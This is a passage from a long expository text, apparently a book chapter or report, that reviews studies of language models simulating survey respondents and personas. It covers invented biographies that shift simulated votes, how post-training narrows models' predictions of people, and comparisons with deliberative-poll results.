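A model that says what someone would conclude after a year of study or a change of career has to invent both what happened to them in that time and how they reacted. Nobody can check this account, because the events never happened. But researchers can study something similar by having a model write part of a simulated person's life story, then asking the simulated person questions that real people have answered.

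In *LLM Generated Persona Is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how much of each simulated voter's description the model wrote. The more it wrote, the more Democratic the simulated American electorate became, until the Democratic candidate won every state.

### From census facts to biographies

The researchers began with profiles that no model had touched. They used census data on how often particular combinations of age, sex, race and state occur, and drew 1,000 profiles for each state. Models then extended these profiles in three ways:

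- an *objective table* of facts that someone could in principle verify, such as income, education and occupation
- a *subjective table*, which added personality scores, quirks, leisure, ideology and political views
- a *free-form biography* written from the basic census facts

The illustration starts with a 32-year-old Hispanic woman in Texas. The objective table adds her job as a financial analyst, and the subjective table adds moderate politics and a habit of correcting people's grammar. In the biography, she is named Elena Moreno, grew up speaking Spanish at home, and has a strong connection to her heritage.

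Six open models (two sizes of Llama, Athene-70B, Nemotron-70B, Mixtral 8x7B and Qwen2.5-72B) wrote about a million personas in total. The researchers then gave a model each persona with a multiple-choice question and told it to answer as that person would. Instructions to stay neutral or avoid stereotypes made no substantial difference.

### More invented detail, more Democratic votes

The first questions concerned the presidential elections of 2016, 2020 and 2024. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and cast the votes, the plain census profiles came closest to the real results, and the simulated electorate moved left as the model added more detail to the profiles. With full biographies, every simulated state voted Democratic in 2024, including Wyoming, where Donald Trump won about 72% of the real vote, so the error there was more than 20 points. The same drift appeared for 2016 and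 2020, even though the model had presumably seen those results in training.

Li and colleagues also had each model vote on behalf of personas written by the other models. The drift persisted, and the researchers call it universal. But Athene and Nemotron are versions of Llama with further training, so four of the six models are closely related.

Another 20 questions covered climate, shopping, education, entertainment and technology. The more of a persona the models wrote, the more often it chose a cleaner $35,000 car over a more polluting $25,000 one, the liberal arts over science and engineering, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. Nobody had put these questions to real people, so this drift is not necessarily an error. The researchers therefore added 500 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, which real Americans had answered. How closely the personas matched those answers again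 depended on the type of persona, more on some topics than on others.

*Digital Twins* (2025), a summary from DAPLab, a Columbia University lab, calls this a "blue-shift" and links it to richer descriptions. Richness alone can't be the cause, because in the interview study, where participants supplied the details themselves, the fuller record roughly halved the error in the twins' average answers. Twins of real people can still lean in a similar direction, as the mega-study's twins did on employers' environmental records, but a model that writes the description has more opportunities to introduce a leaning.

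### How small leanings add up

The model writes a biography one detail at a time. The census facts don't specify the person's job, so the model generates one that its prior makes likely. It then adds a pastime that fits the facts and the job, and perhaps a political outlook that fits all of these. The prompt for the survey question therefore contains invented details as well as census facts, and the model conditions its answer on both.

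Inventing details need not change the average prediction. If a model's expectations were fully consistent, then

P(vote | facts) = Σ P(vote | facts, detail) × P(detail | facts)

where the sum runs over all the details it might write. Spelling out a detail would make predictions for individual personas more varied, but the average would stay the same. The drift therefore suggests that the models wrote some details more often than their direct answers to the plain profiles assumed, or reacted to them differently once they were on the page.

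Suppose a model has to predict the vote of a 50-year-old white man in Ohio. It first invents his job, then decides whether he volunteers in his community. In this made-up example, it writes about school jobs and volunteering too often:

| Detail | Share of real men like him | Share of the model's stories |
|---|---|---|
| Works in a school | 10% | 40% |
| Volunteers, if he works in a school | 30% | 70% |
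| Volunteers, if he works elsewhere | 10% | 40% |

Suppose also that the chance of a Democratic vote is 70% for school workers who volunteer and 50% for those who don't. For men who work elsewhere, it is 55% for volunteers and 35% for the rest. The prediction then changes as the story grows:

| Stage | One story, in which he teaches and volunteers | Average over stories with realistic details | Average over the model's stories |
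|---|---|---|---|
| Census facts only | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| Job added | 56% | 39% | 45% |
| Volunteering added | 70% | 39% | 51% |

Both details are plausible and neither mentions politics, but together they turn a voter who would probably choose the Republican into one who, on average, slightly favors the Democrat. If the model had to name one candidate and always named the likelier one, even a small lean could decide the vote.

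A second problem would remain even if the details were realistic. In another run, the model might write that the man works in a warehouse and doesn't volunteer, and the prediction would then be 35%. The two predictions differ by 35 points, although neither story contains more information about the real man than the census profile did.

The subjective tables lead to the same result more directly, because the model itself fills in the person's ideology and political views, which nearly determine how the person votes.

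Li and colleagues examined the personas' wording to find the source of the leaning. As the models wrote more, the text became more positive and subjective. Biographies of Floridians often contained words such as "love", "proud" and "community" and rarely mentioned hardship. The researchers suggest that this warmth skews the answers, particularly on social issues. Their explanation is plausible, but the warmth and the votes both changed as the text grew, so the pattern alone can't show that one caused the other.

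Other comparisons have found similar habits in models' writing. Prama, Dodds and Danforth, in *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings*, compared eight simulated social types with real people in Bangladesh. The models' text scored higher for positive sentiment than the people's, at 5.99 compared with 5.60. Venkit, Li and colleagues audited 1,512 personas written by three assistant models and found that they emphasized race and used culturally coded language more than people's own accounts. Elena Moreno's biography, which emphasizes her heritage, fits that pattern.

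### Life stories from base models

Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) at the University of California, Berkeley, have had better results with lives that a model invented. For *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, they asked a base model, which has learned only to predict text, an open question beginning "Tell me about yourself". They did not specify whom it should write about, and collected about 10,000 first-person life stories, which they call backstories. One narrator, now over 60, recalls breakfasts of Kool-Aid mixed with powdered milk.

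The researchers then estimated each narrator's age, income, education, race and gender. Where a story didn't make one of these clear, they had a model answer a question about it 40 times as the narrator and recorded how often it gave each answer. They matched each real survey respondent with the most similar narrator, and put that narrator's story and the respondent's demographic facts in the prompt. For comparison, they tried a short biography that only listed those facts, and stories that an assistant model had written to fit those facts.

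They scored the results by Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution of answers has to move, and how far, to match another. A lower score means a closer match. The last column shows the distance between two random halves of the real sample.

| Answering model and survey topic | Short biography | Base model's story | Assistant's story | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, food and medicine | 0.254 | 0.227 | 0.244 | 0.057 |
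| Llama 3, politics | 0.348 | 0.313 | 0.419 | 0.091 |
| Llama 3, AI | 0.296 | 0.288 | 0.302 | 0.081 |
| Mixtral, food and medicine | 0.260 | 0.247 | 0.236 | 0.057 |
| Mixtral, politics | 0.359 | 0.392 | 0.378 | 0.091 |
| Mixtral, AI | 0.237 | 0.320 | 0.215 | 0.081 |

Moon and colleagues say that backstories consistently beat the alternatives, but the base model's stories beat the short biography in only four of the six rows. The assistant's stories most resemble Li and colleagues' biographies. As Li and colleagues' results would suggest, the assistant's stories did worse than the short biography on politics with both answering models. On the other two topics, however, Mixtral scored best with them.

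Which model answered mattered much more than which model wrote the stories. On food and medicine, using the assistant version of Llama 3 to answer instead of the base version raised the distance for the base model's stories from 0.227 to 0.413.

*Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) used longer stories. To write each one, a base model answered up to ten questions from the American Voices Project, which was also the source of the interview script for Park and colleagues' study. The prompt for each question included all the earlier answers, so an invented childhood could influence what the narrator later said about politics or race. An assistant model rejected answers that contradicted earlier ones or drifted into irrelevant text such as computer code, but it didn't otherwise restrict their content.

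The filter missed some errors. One narrator writes "As mentioned earlier" about living in New Jersey, though no earlier answer mentions it. Still, the base models produced more varied people than chat models, which kept writing about young professionals in technology no matter which demographic group the researchers wanted. In one chat model's example, Alex Rivera discovers programming at a summer camp, becomes a software engineer, runs half-marathons and makes pasta for friends.

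Kang and colleagues tested whether their simulated partisans rated the two parties as real partisans do. In a Pew survey, Democrats' and Republicans' ratings of the same party differed by about 1.6 points. The difference was about 0.1 when the base model Mistral-Small had only a list of demographic answers, and just over 1 when it had the long backstories. GPT-4o, an assistant model that role-played from expert-style notes on a backstory, came closer, at 1.3 to 1.5. But its answers varied so little that the difference, measured against that variation, was more than 50% too large. Mistral-Small with backstories matched the full distribution of answers better.

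Longer invented stories also improved the results on a second survey, about how each party thinks the other sees it. Distances fell as the average story grew from about 600 to 2,100 words. Filtering out inconsistent answers reduced the distances by 41% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans.

Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, concludes from this work that many reported failures of simulation come from telling an assistant to play a role, not from a limitation of language models themselves.

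### Why more text helped in one case and hurt in the other

| | Li and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides the details | A model extending a profile it is given | A model writing freely, after which researchers pick stories that fit real respondents |
| Kind of model writing | Models working from instructions, some of them assistants | Base models |
| What counts as success | The right votes and opinions for the whole population | The right spread of answers within each party |
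| Effect of more invented text | Votes move further from reality | Answers move closer to reality |

The two studies measured different things, so their results in the last row don't contradict each other. Kang and colleagues matched stories to respondents by party, among other characteristics, and scored Democrats and Republicans separately. If the base models had written far too many Democrats, the matching would have corrected most of the excess before scoring. Their results therefore can't show whether base models share the leaning that Li and colleagues found.

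They also don't isolate the effect of the writer. Most of the alternatives Kang and colleagues tried gave the same base models a shorter description, so the comparison shows that a long, consistent story helps a base model answer, but not what would have happened if an assistant had written equally long stories. Moon and colleagues' comparison comes closer to testing that, and its results were mixed.

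### From invented people to one real person

Both lines of work study populations, or invented people who stand in for them. The Berkeley method represents a real respondent with the life story of a fictional person who has similar demographics. Kang and colleagues say they do not claim that a backstory alone can fully simulate a real individual. Their score couldn't detect it if one did, because it depends only on the distribution of answers, which would stay the same if two simulated Democrats swapped theirs.

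Researchers who simulate a population can also correct it afterwards. *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* describes a system that has a model turn real people's social media posts into narratives, then reweights the set to match a population. Researchers can't correct invented versions of one person this way, because they have no data to match them to. Nobody knows, for example, what share of the possible versions of Ruth would support a petrol tax after a year of studying taxation.

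A forecast for Ruth would at least begin with her real record, which might keep the model's inventions closer to who she is. These studies don't show how much that would help. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), which studies how models fabricate profiles of their users, has a design that could partly measure this. It creates users with 15 known attributes and reveals only three facts about each, so researchers can compare what a model fills in with the true attributes. Some of the users are designed to defy the stereotype of their occupation. But a model wrote 72 of these users too, and the attributes describe who they are now, not who they might become.

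In the Berkeley work, the simulated economic games come closest to covering untried circumstances. Kang took pairs of human experiments on how partisans treat each other and recombined their dates, wording and pools of participants to give eight versions of each game. Only two of the eight have been run with real people. Moon and colleagues say they have not yet simulated medium- or long-term changes in attitude.

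A cautious forecaster could have the model invent many futures for Ruth instead of one. The variation between them would give some idea of how much her record leaves open. Averaging them would remove the effect of chance in any single story, but not a leaning that all the stories share. For the man in Ohio, averaging thousands of the model's stories would still give 51% instead of 39%.

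## How assistant training changes a model's picture of people

Kang and colleagues used base models partly because chat models kept writing about young professionals in technology. That choice reflects a concern that post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, may narrow the range of people whose opinions the model can reproduce. The concern goes back to *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), by Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues. Researchers have since compared many base models with the assistants built from them, and the assistants usually predict people less well. Some of the exceptions matter for reflective views.

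### What each stage of training rewards

A base model learns to predict text that people happened to write, and it scores higher the more probability it gives to the words that came next. If 55% of residents who write about a car-free centre support it, the model scores best in the long run by giving support a probability of 55%. It scores very badly when somebody expresses a view to which it gave almost no probability, so it learns to spread probability over everything people write.

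Instruction tuning scores the model in the same way but on different text. The model now imitates example answers to users' requests, so it learns what a good assistant would write, which is a much narrower range than what people write. Preference training drops imitation and rewards answers that raters prefer. Reasoning training rewards final answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a maths problem. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) describes this as the dominant way to train reasoning models.

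Rewards act on probabilities differently from imitation. Training usually maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the ideal result of this trade-off:

new probability ∝ base probability × exp(β × reward)

Here β measures how strongly the training shifts the model, and it is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose the base model would write a supportive comment about the car-free centre 55% of the time and an opposing one 45% of the time, and that 60% of raters prefer the supportive comment. Under the standard way of turning comparisons into rewards, each unit of β multiplies the odds of a supportive comment by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5.

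| β | Supportive comments |
|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 55% |
| 1 | 65% |
| 5 | 90% |
| 10 | 99% |

When a modest majority of raters prefers one kind of answer, the trained model gives that kind almost every time. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this narrowing to the goal of maximizing average reward, a pressure that the usual penalty for drifting from the original model counteracts but does not remove. In a small demonstration, *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) started with a model that solved database problems in five different styles. After reward training with the usual penalty, most of its solutions were in a single style. A penalty for dropping any of the original styles preserved much more variety.

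Rewards are only part of the explanation. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the open model Olmo 3 through each stage of its training. They had each version answer the same prompts 16 times and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

| Version | Change from imitating examples | Change from preference training | Change from checked-answer rewards | Variety left |
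|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Ordinary assistant | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| Rewards applied directly to the base model | – | – | −7% | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety came from imitation, the training stage that resembles text prediction. The reasoning model's examples all came from two other models, so it learned to match a narrow source. Both were also reasoning models, and some of the narrowing may have come from their own reward training. On prompts about contested values, the reasoning model lost 78% of the base model's variety, and turning off its written reasoning did not restore it.

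Using only human answers and human judgements doesn't solve the problem either. In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained two models on answers posted to online forums and voted on by other users. Giving more weight to popular answers made the models worse at predicting unseen human answers than weighting all answers equally. Giving more weight to unpopular answers also made them worse, and so did all 40 random shuffles of the weights. The uneven weighting itself makes the predictions worse, because people's actual answers include the ones that nobody votes for.

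### Small losses across 208,021 participants

The largest test of how post-training affects predictions of people uses Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments that Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled for *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. It contains nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 participants. A model reads each transcript up to the point where the participant responds, and is scored on the probability it gives to that response. In a word-recognition task, one participant pressed the key meaning that "seaplane" is not an English word. To score well on that response, a model has to give some probability to a mistake.

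Binz and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen, Llama and Olmo models, and the base version did better in almost every direct comparison. They report the losses as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual scores. The average loss was 0.11 for instruction tuning, 0.14 for reasoning training and 0.07 for vision training, which teaches a model to process images.

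These effects are small but consistent. Researchers conventionally call even 0.2 a small effect. If the scores followed a bell curve, a loss of 0.14 would mean that a randomly chosen score from the reasoning model was worse than one from the base model about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

The loss from instruction tuning has grown with each generation of Qwen, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same period, so the wider gap doesn't necessarily mean that newer assistants predict people worse than older ones.

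Overconfidence can't be the only reason post-trained models predict people's choices less well than base models do. If post-training only made models put too much probability on the answers they already favored, their most likely answer would match people's choices as often as the base model's does. Binz and colleagues found that it matched less often in experiments with a fixed set of options. The losses were largest in experiments on language and reasoning. People often reason by shortcuts, and the researchers suggest that base models learn these from text before reasoning training replaces them with correct methods.

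The effects may not be as small for reflective views. In Psych-201, a model predicting someone's fiftieth choice has usually seen the previous 49, so it relies less on its prior. When asked what someone would think after a year of study, a model has no such series of similar answers to use.

### Repeated games and first moves

Much larger differences appear when people respond to one another over several rounds. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with the assistants their developers made from them. The models predicted 10,050 human decisions in repeated games. In one, a bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that loses value each round, and the model estimates the probability that the human will accept the latest offer. The model whose probabilities correlated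 better with the human decisions won the comparison.

| Setting | Base model won | Assistant won |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated games of cooperation and coordination | 81 | 13 |
| *All repeated games* | *213* | *22* |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Telling the models to predict what a human would do, or describing the player as selfish or emotional, did not close the gap. Base models also won about five times as often as assistants when both received the same prompts.

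The count overstates how much independent evidence there is, because many of the models are closely related and all of them predicted the same people's choices. It also doesn't show the size of each win. The typical difference in correlation was substantial in bargaining, growing from 0.22 among the smallest models to 0.36 among the largest, but only 0.04 to 0.11 in the games of cooperation and coordination.

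In the reversal shown in the last two rows, assistants won when people made a single decision with no history behind it. This is evidence that post-training did more than damage the models' knowledge of people, which should have made assistants lose everywhere. The same pattern appeared within the repeated games, where assistants won the first round of bargaining by 61 comparisons to 32 but lost the later rounds by 82 to 4.

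Shapira and colleagues explain this as a lean toward normative behaviour, meaning what people ought to do according to theory or social approval. In one-shot games, people's choices correlated at 0.62 with the standard theoretical solution. Assistants' predictions were closer to that solution than base models' were (0.41 compared with 0.28), so the lean made them more accurate. After several rounds, people retaliate, bluff and respond to how the other player has treated them, and the lean makes predictions less accurate. But one-shot games are common in textbooks, so the assistants may simply have been better at reproducing familiar material.

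When a person spends a year thinking about a question, their earlier experiences also affect their later thinking. They may distrust one source because an earlier one misled them, or harden their view after an unpleasant argument. If assistants underestimate effects like these, they will predict someone's first considered reaction better than the view that person reaches after long reflection. Nobody has tested that directly, and reacting to an opponent in a game is different from weighing arguments.

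### Agreement helps the assistant and disagreement hurts it

In *SIMBENCH*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) combined 20 datasets of human answers, on subjects from political attitudes to moral dilemmas, into one benchmark that tests how well a model predicts the distribution of a group's answers. A perfect prediction scores 100, and giving every option the same probability scores 0. They compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions and sorted the questions by normalized entropy, a measure of disagreement that is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when people divide evenly among the options.

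Instruction tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on the questions where people agreed most. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement rose, with a correlation of −0.94, and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, which for two options is a split of roughly 76% to 24%. On more evenly divided questions, the tuned models did worse than the base models. The correlation comes from a plot of averages over groups of questions, so individual questions probably follow the pattern less closely.

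Hu and colleagues estimate that two opposing effects produce this trade-off. Instruction tuning directly added 6.46 points, probably because tuned models follow the task's instructions better. It also subtracted 1.74 points by making the models' predictions less spread out.

No survey can show whether careful thought brings people together. If it does, as Smith originally argued, an assistant's narrow predictions could match reflective views better than a base model's wide ones, provided the narrow ones centre on the right answer. If people still disagree after reflecting, the assistant will understate how divided they are. Its confidence is not evidence for either possibility, because training makes it confident in both cases.

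Part of SimBench's result may also arise because the researchers read the base models' probabilities directly but asked the tuned models to state percentages. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) separated the two tasks by giving each to both kinds of model. In the first, a model repeatedly answers an open question as a survey participant, and the researchers add up the answers. In the second, it estimates what percentage of people chose each option. The table shows how far the models' predictions were from real Americans' answers to 59 questions about the economy, averaged over the general public and six social groups. Lower scores are better, and predicting equal percentages for every option would score 0.582.

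| Model | Answering as participants: base | Answering as participants: assistant | Estimating percentages: base | Estimating percentages: assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3, 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3, 32B | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |

The assistants did worse than their base models in every case when they played participants, and two of the three did worse than a guess of equal percentages would have. But they matched or beat their base models when they estimated percentages. Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable assistant, reached 0.267 on the estimation task. Assistants therefore seem to retain a good deal of information about public opinion that they don't express when they play a member of the public.

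When playing participants, base models also shrank differences between groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, to about 70% of their real size, while assistants roughly doubled them. The mega-study's twins, which also ran on an assistant, exaggerated the link between conservatism and views on regulation by a similar factor.

Building on Marks and colleagues' account of the Assistant character, Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that an assistant asked to be a Republican produces that character's impression of a Republican. They acknowledge a simpler possibility, that post-training just makes outputs less varied, but that alone doesn't readily explain why the differences between groups grew.

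These results suggest that it is better to ask an assistant how likely Ruth would be to support a petrol tax after studying it than to tell the assistant to answer as Ruth. The studies tested this approach on groups but not on individuals.

### When a model cannot represent the opposing view

An assistant with a narrow default could still be useful if it set that default aside when told about a person who thinks differently. Dierking and colleagues tested whether training preserves that ability. They took questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that express opposing values, such as individual choice and loyalty to the group. They trained copies of three models to favour one side and checked them at intervals.

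The models soon chose the favoured side on nearly every new question. With more training, they also became worse at giving the opposite answer when the prompt explicitly told them to. This happened even on questions about work and family, which the researchers had left out of the training. The decline also occurred, but later, when the models wrote answers in their own words.

Refusal explained only a small share of the failures. The researchers also asked the models to identify which of the two answers expressed the opposing value, without adopting it, and performance declined at a similar rate. This is a worse problem than a strong default for someone trying to predict a particular person's view, because a more detailed description of the person won't help a model that can't match the description to an answer.

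A little extra training on recognition questions largely reversed the loss. Llama 3.1 models that could hardly follow or recognize the opposing side rose above 90% on both abilities, while mostly keeping their trained defaults. The recognition questions closely resembled the instructions used in the main test, so some of the recovery may have come from practice with the wording.

Commercial training is not this one-sided, and the models could already follow either side before the experiment began. The result is better read as a warning about what sustained training toward one answer can do, and it is most relevant to the values that assistant training promotes most consistently.

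### Personas that pass every reflection test

A forecast of what someone would conclude on reflection implies a contrast with what they think now. A model that portrays everyone as careful from the start makes that contrast harder to see.

Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfectly Imperfect*, studied this with cognitive reflection tests, which are made up of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. One puzzle asks how much dirt is in a hole 3 feet deep, wide and long. The answer is none, because a hole contains no dirt, but many people calculate 27 cubic feet. The researchers gave two tests of four puzzles each to 473 adults, then to simulated people whose descriptions included their personality, how much they enjoyed thinking, and a level of reflection from 0 to 4.

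In four runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 471 personas each, every persona answered every puzzle correctly, regardless of its assigned level of reflection. On the newer of the two tests, real people gave the tempting wrong answer 41% of the time and the correct one 36% of the time. The same personas reproduced their assigned personality traits well on questionnaires, so a researcher who checked only the questionnaires would have missed the failure.

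Other recent models do make these mistakes. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the tempting answer on the older test 33.3% of the time, the same as the researchers' estimate for people who had never seen the puzzles. But its personas' scores were distributed differently from people's. Half of the personas got everything right, and most of the others got nearly everything wrong. Only 20% scored 2 or 3 out of 4, compared with 73% of people. The model seems to have divided the population into reflective and unreflective types.

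Some models made the mistakes more often when they could reason before answering. In a smaller comparison, Claude Sonnet 5 gave tempting wrong answers 17.3% of the time with reasoning and 2.3% without it, and one version of DeepSeek V4-Pro gave them 12.7% and 1.1% of the time. A plausible explanation is that these models answer correctly by default and have to work out deliberately what an unreflective person would say. GPT-5.6 Sol made one such mistake in 2,400 answers, whether or not it used extended reasoning. Weatherhead and colleagues consider reasoning training a possible cause of the differences between models, but they didn't compare base models with assistants, so they can't establish that it is.

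Puzzles with a correct answer are only a partial guide to how people form opinions, so the researchers also asked people and personas to write about two decisions, including whether to take a prescribed medicine after seeing a video that questioned its safety. They looked for 15 behaviours in the answers. In every run, 8 to 11 of these were at least 20 percentage points more common among the personas than among people. For example, the personas were much more likely to consult regulators and official guidance, and to appeal to fairness or loyalty.

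Suppose Omar currently rates a car-free centre at 40 out of 100. A model answering as Omar gives 65 for today and 70 for a year from now, after he has studied the question. The model's two answers differ by only 5 points. Its later answer differs from Omar's real rating by 30 points, but 25 of those come from the model's error about what he thinks today. Neither difference is a sound estimate of how far reflection would move him.

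### Training a model on what people do

Post-training can also make a model better at predicting people. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) further trained a Llama model on choices from psychology experiments. When they tested it on Psych-201 experiments outside its training data, it predicted people better than before, with an average effect of 0.28 (standard error 0.10), about twice the average loss from reasoning training. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, assistants trained directly on human forum answers also wrote answers closer to people's in length and variety, including on a forum they had not trained on.

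What a model imitates therefore matters more than whether it has had further training. But Centaur's advantage depends on the test. On SimBench, ordinary instruction tuning raised the score of the Llama base model Centaur was built on to 16.6, while Centaur reached 8.5. Centaur preserved disagreement better than the ordinary assistant but did worse where people agreed. In the mega-study, Centaur was no better than GPT-4.1 at predicting individuals.

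*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism by which people reach their choices and could fit almost any data with regular patterns. A forecaster can ignore this objection when predicting choices in another laboratory task. The objection has more force for predictions of what people would conclude after long reflection, because a model would have to extrapolate from ordinary choices to a process that rarely appears in its training data.

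The success of the interview twins is a stronger reply to the case against assistants. Among Park and colleagues' twins without extra training, the most accurate ran on Claude Opus 5.5, an assistant. Another assistant, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had the best score on SimBench, 40.8, compared with 15.9 for the best base model. But the leading companies don't release their base models, so these comparisons are between very capable assistants and much weaker base models. They don't show whether Claude's own base model would have predicted the participants even better.

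In Psych-201, adding information about the participant changed the accuracy of predictions by between −0.02 and 0.02 on the same scale, for base models and assistants alike. This result has little bearing on personas based on two-hour interviews, because the descriptions were thin, covering at most age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnosis and questionnaire scores. The prompt also already contained the person's earlier responses in the same experiment, which probably reveal more about their next response than their age does.

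### Approved answers and considered answers

Shapira and colleagues describe assistants as predicting behaviour that people endorse instead of behaviour they exhibit. This normative lean could seem like an advantage in predicting a person's reflective view, which is supposed to be one the person would endorse. If people approve of patience and dislike their own retaliation, a model that leaves out the retaliation may be closer to their considered judgement than to their conduct.

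Whether that works depends on whose approval the training uses. One could picture reflection as working like the formula at the start of this section, with a person starting from several possible opinions and giving more weight to those they find better supported. The rewards would be the person's own, so they would differ between Ruth, who might come to care most about clean air, and Omar, who might care most about shopkeepers. Preference training usually applies rewards pooled from many raters, so it pushes the model's answers for Ruth and Omar in the same direction.

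The raters compared answers from an assistant, often without studying the subject, and people may want an assistant to be more thorough and even-handed than they would be themselves. Their approval is evidence about what people like to hear from a chatbot. The answers they approve of might match what someone would conclude after a year of reading about petrol taxes, but the training doesn't test whether they do.

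## Opinions after balanced information

Deliberative polls measure what people conclude after studying a subject. The organisers survey a random sample of the public, give the participants balanced information and several days to discuss it, then survey them again. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method to find out what people would think if they had time to consider an issue in depth, which is close to the definition of a reflective view. The second survey provides the participants' average opinion after deliberation, which most tests of simulated people lack.

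### A weekend in Dallas

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes America in One Room, an event that brought 526 registered voters to Dallas in September 2019. The briefing materials gave the strongest arguments for and against 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. From Thursday to Sunday, participants discussed the proposals in moderated groups of about 13 and questioned panels of experts who disagreed with one another. They gave their opinions in confidential questionnaires, and nobody asked them to reach a consensus. A control group of 844 voters answered much the same questions twice without the briefings or discussions.

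Some opinions changed a great deal. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, and Democrats also became more opposed to the idea, with opposition rising from 58% to 75%. Republican support for DACA, which protects people brought to the country illegally as children, rose from 36% to 61%. According to Stanford News (2021), the two parties moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals that had sharply polarized them. The control group's opinions barely changed.

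It is less clear how long the changes lasted. The educational website PolicyEd (2022) includes a question for students about why participants "ultimately went back to their old views". If they did, the second survey recorded their views at the end of an unusual weekend, which may not be what they would conclude in the long run.

### The same briefings for simulated voters

In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) used the experiment to distinguish a model's ability to reproduce a person's opinion from its ability to predict how that person would revise it. For example, the first ability is needed to report what a typical Republican thinks about refugees, and the second to predict how that person would respond to a balanced account of refugee policy. The interview study and the mega-study mostly tested the first.

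The researchers gave each model 13 demographic facts about a participant, including party, age and income, and asked for answers on a scale from 0 to 10. They then put the briefing in the prompt and asked again. The second prompt did not include the model's first answer, so a persona's "shift" is the difference between two separate predictions.

The main result comes from five questions about "those people", meaning supporters of the opposing party. On four of the five, a higher score means more hostility.

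| Who answered | Personas | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Real participants | – | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | 526 | +0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 526 | −1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | −1.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100 | +0.02 |

People became less hostile, while GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile. The personas of Gemini, Claude and Llama also became less hostile, but their shift was five to seven times as large as people's, and DeepSeek's hardly changed. The researchers found that GPT-5.1's personas moved in the opposite direction from people on four of these five questions (80%), compared with 12 of the 47 policy questions (26%).

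### One item scored backwards

The fifth question asks whether those people have good reasons for their views, so a higher score means less hostility. Wali and Tayyab average it with the others without reversing its scores. This hides much of the change in people, who became a point more charitable on that item.

| Statement about "those people" | Real participants | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
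| Don't know enough | −0.01 | +1.28 | −1.18 |
| Believe untrue things | −0.30 | +0.46 | −2.37 |
| Aren't thinking clearly | −1.41 | +0.17 | −3.25 |
| Have good reasons | +1.01 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| Look out for their own interests | −0.35 | +0.67 | +0.13 |
| *Average as published* | *−0.21* | *+0.50* | *−1.36* |
| *Average with "good reasons" reversed* | *−0.62* | *+0.53* | *−1.31* |

With that item reversed, Gemini's shift is about twice the human shift instead of six and a half times. GPT-5.1 still shifts in the opposite direction from people. Its average did so on all five items, but the researchers didn't count its slight fall on "good reasons" as a reversal. Wali and Tayyab don't give item-by-item results for Claude or Llama, so nobody can correct those models' figures from the published tables.

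A model's answers can also shift in the same direction as people's and still end up further from them. This happened with Gemini, whose average answers to the five questions were 0.74 points from people's before the briefing and 1.43 points from people's new averages afterwards. GPT-5.1's answers started 1.57 points away, mainly because its personas thought too well of the other party. The personas became more hostile after the briefing, which brought their answers to within 1.15 points of people's new averages.

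On these questions, neither model did as well as assuming that nobody would change their mind. Using the averages from people's first survey to predict those in their second gives an error of 0.62 points. Adding GPT-5.1's predicted shifts to the first survey's averages raises the error to 1.15, and adding Gemini's raises it to 1.34.

### Pasta, chess and gardening

To check whether the political content of the briefings caused the shifts, Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefings with Wikipedia articles on subjects such as the history of pasta, the rules of chess and gardening. GPT-5.1's and Gemini's personas both became 0.75 points less hostile towards the other party, more than three times the published human shift. The content of these articles is not a plausible cause, so something about the procedure itself must have changed the answers.

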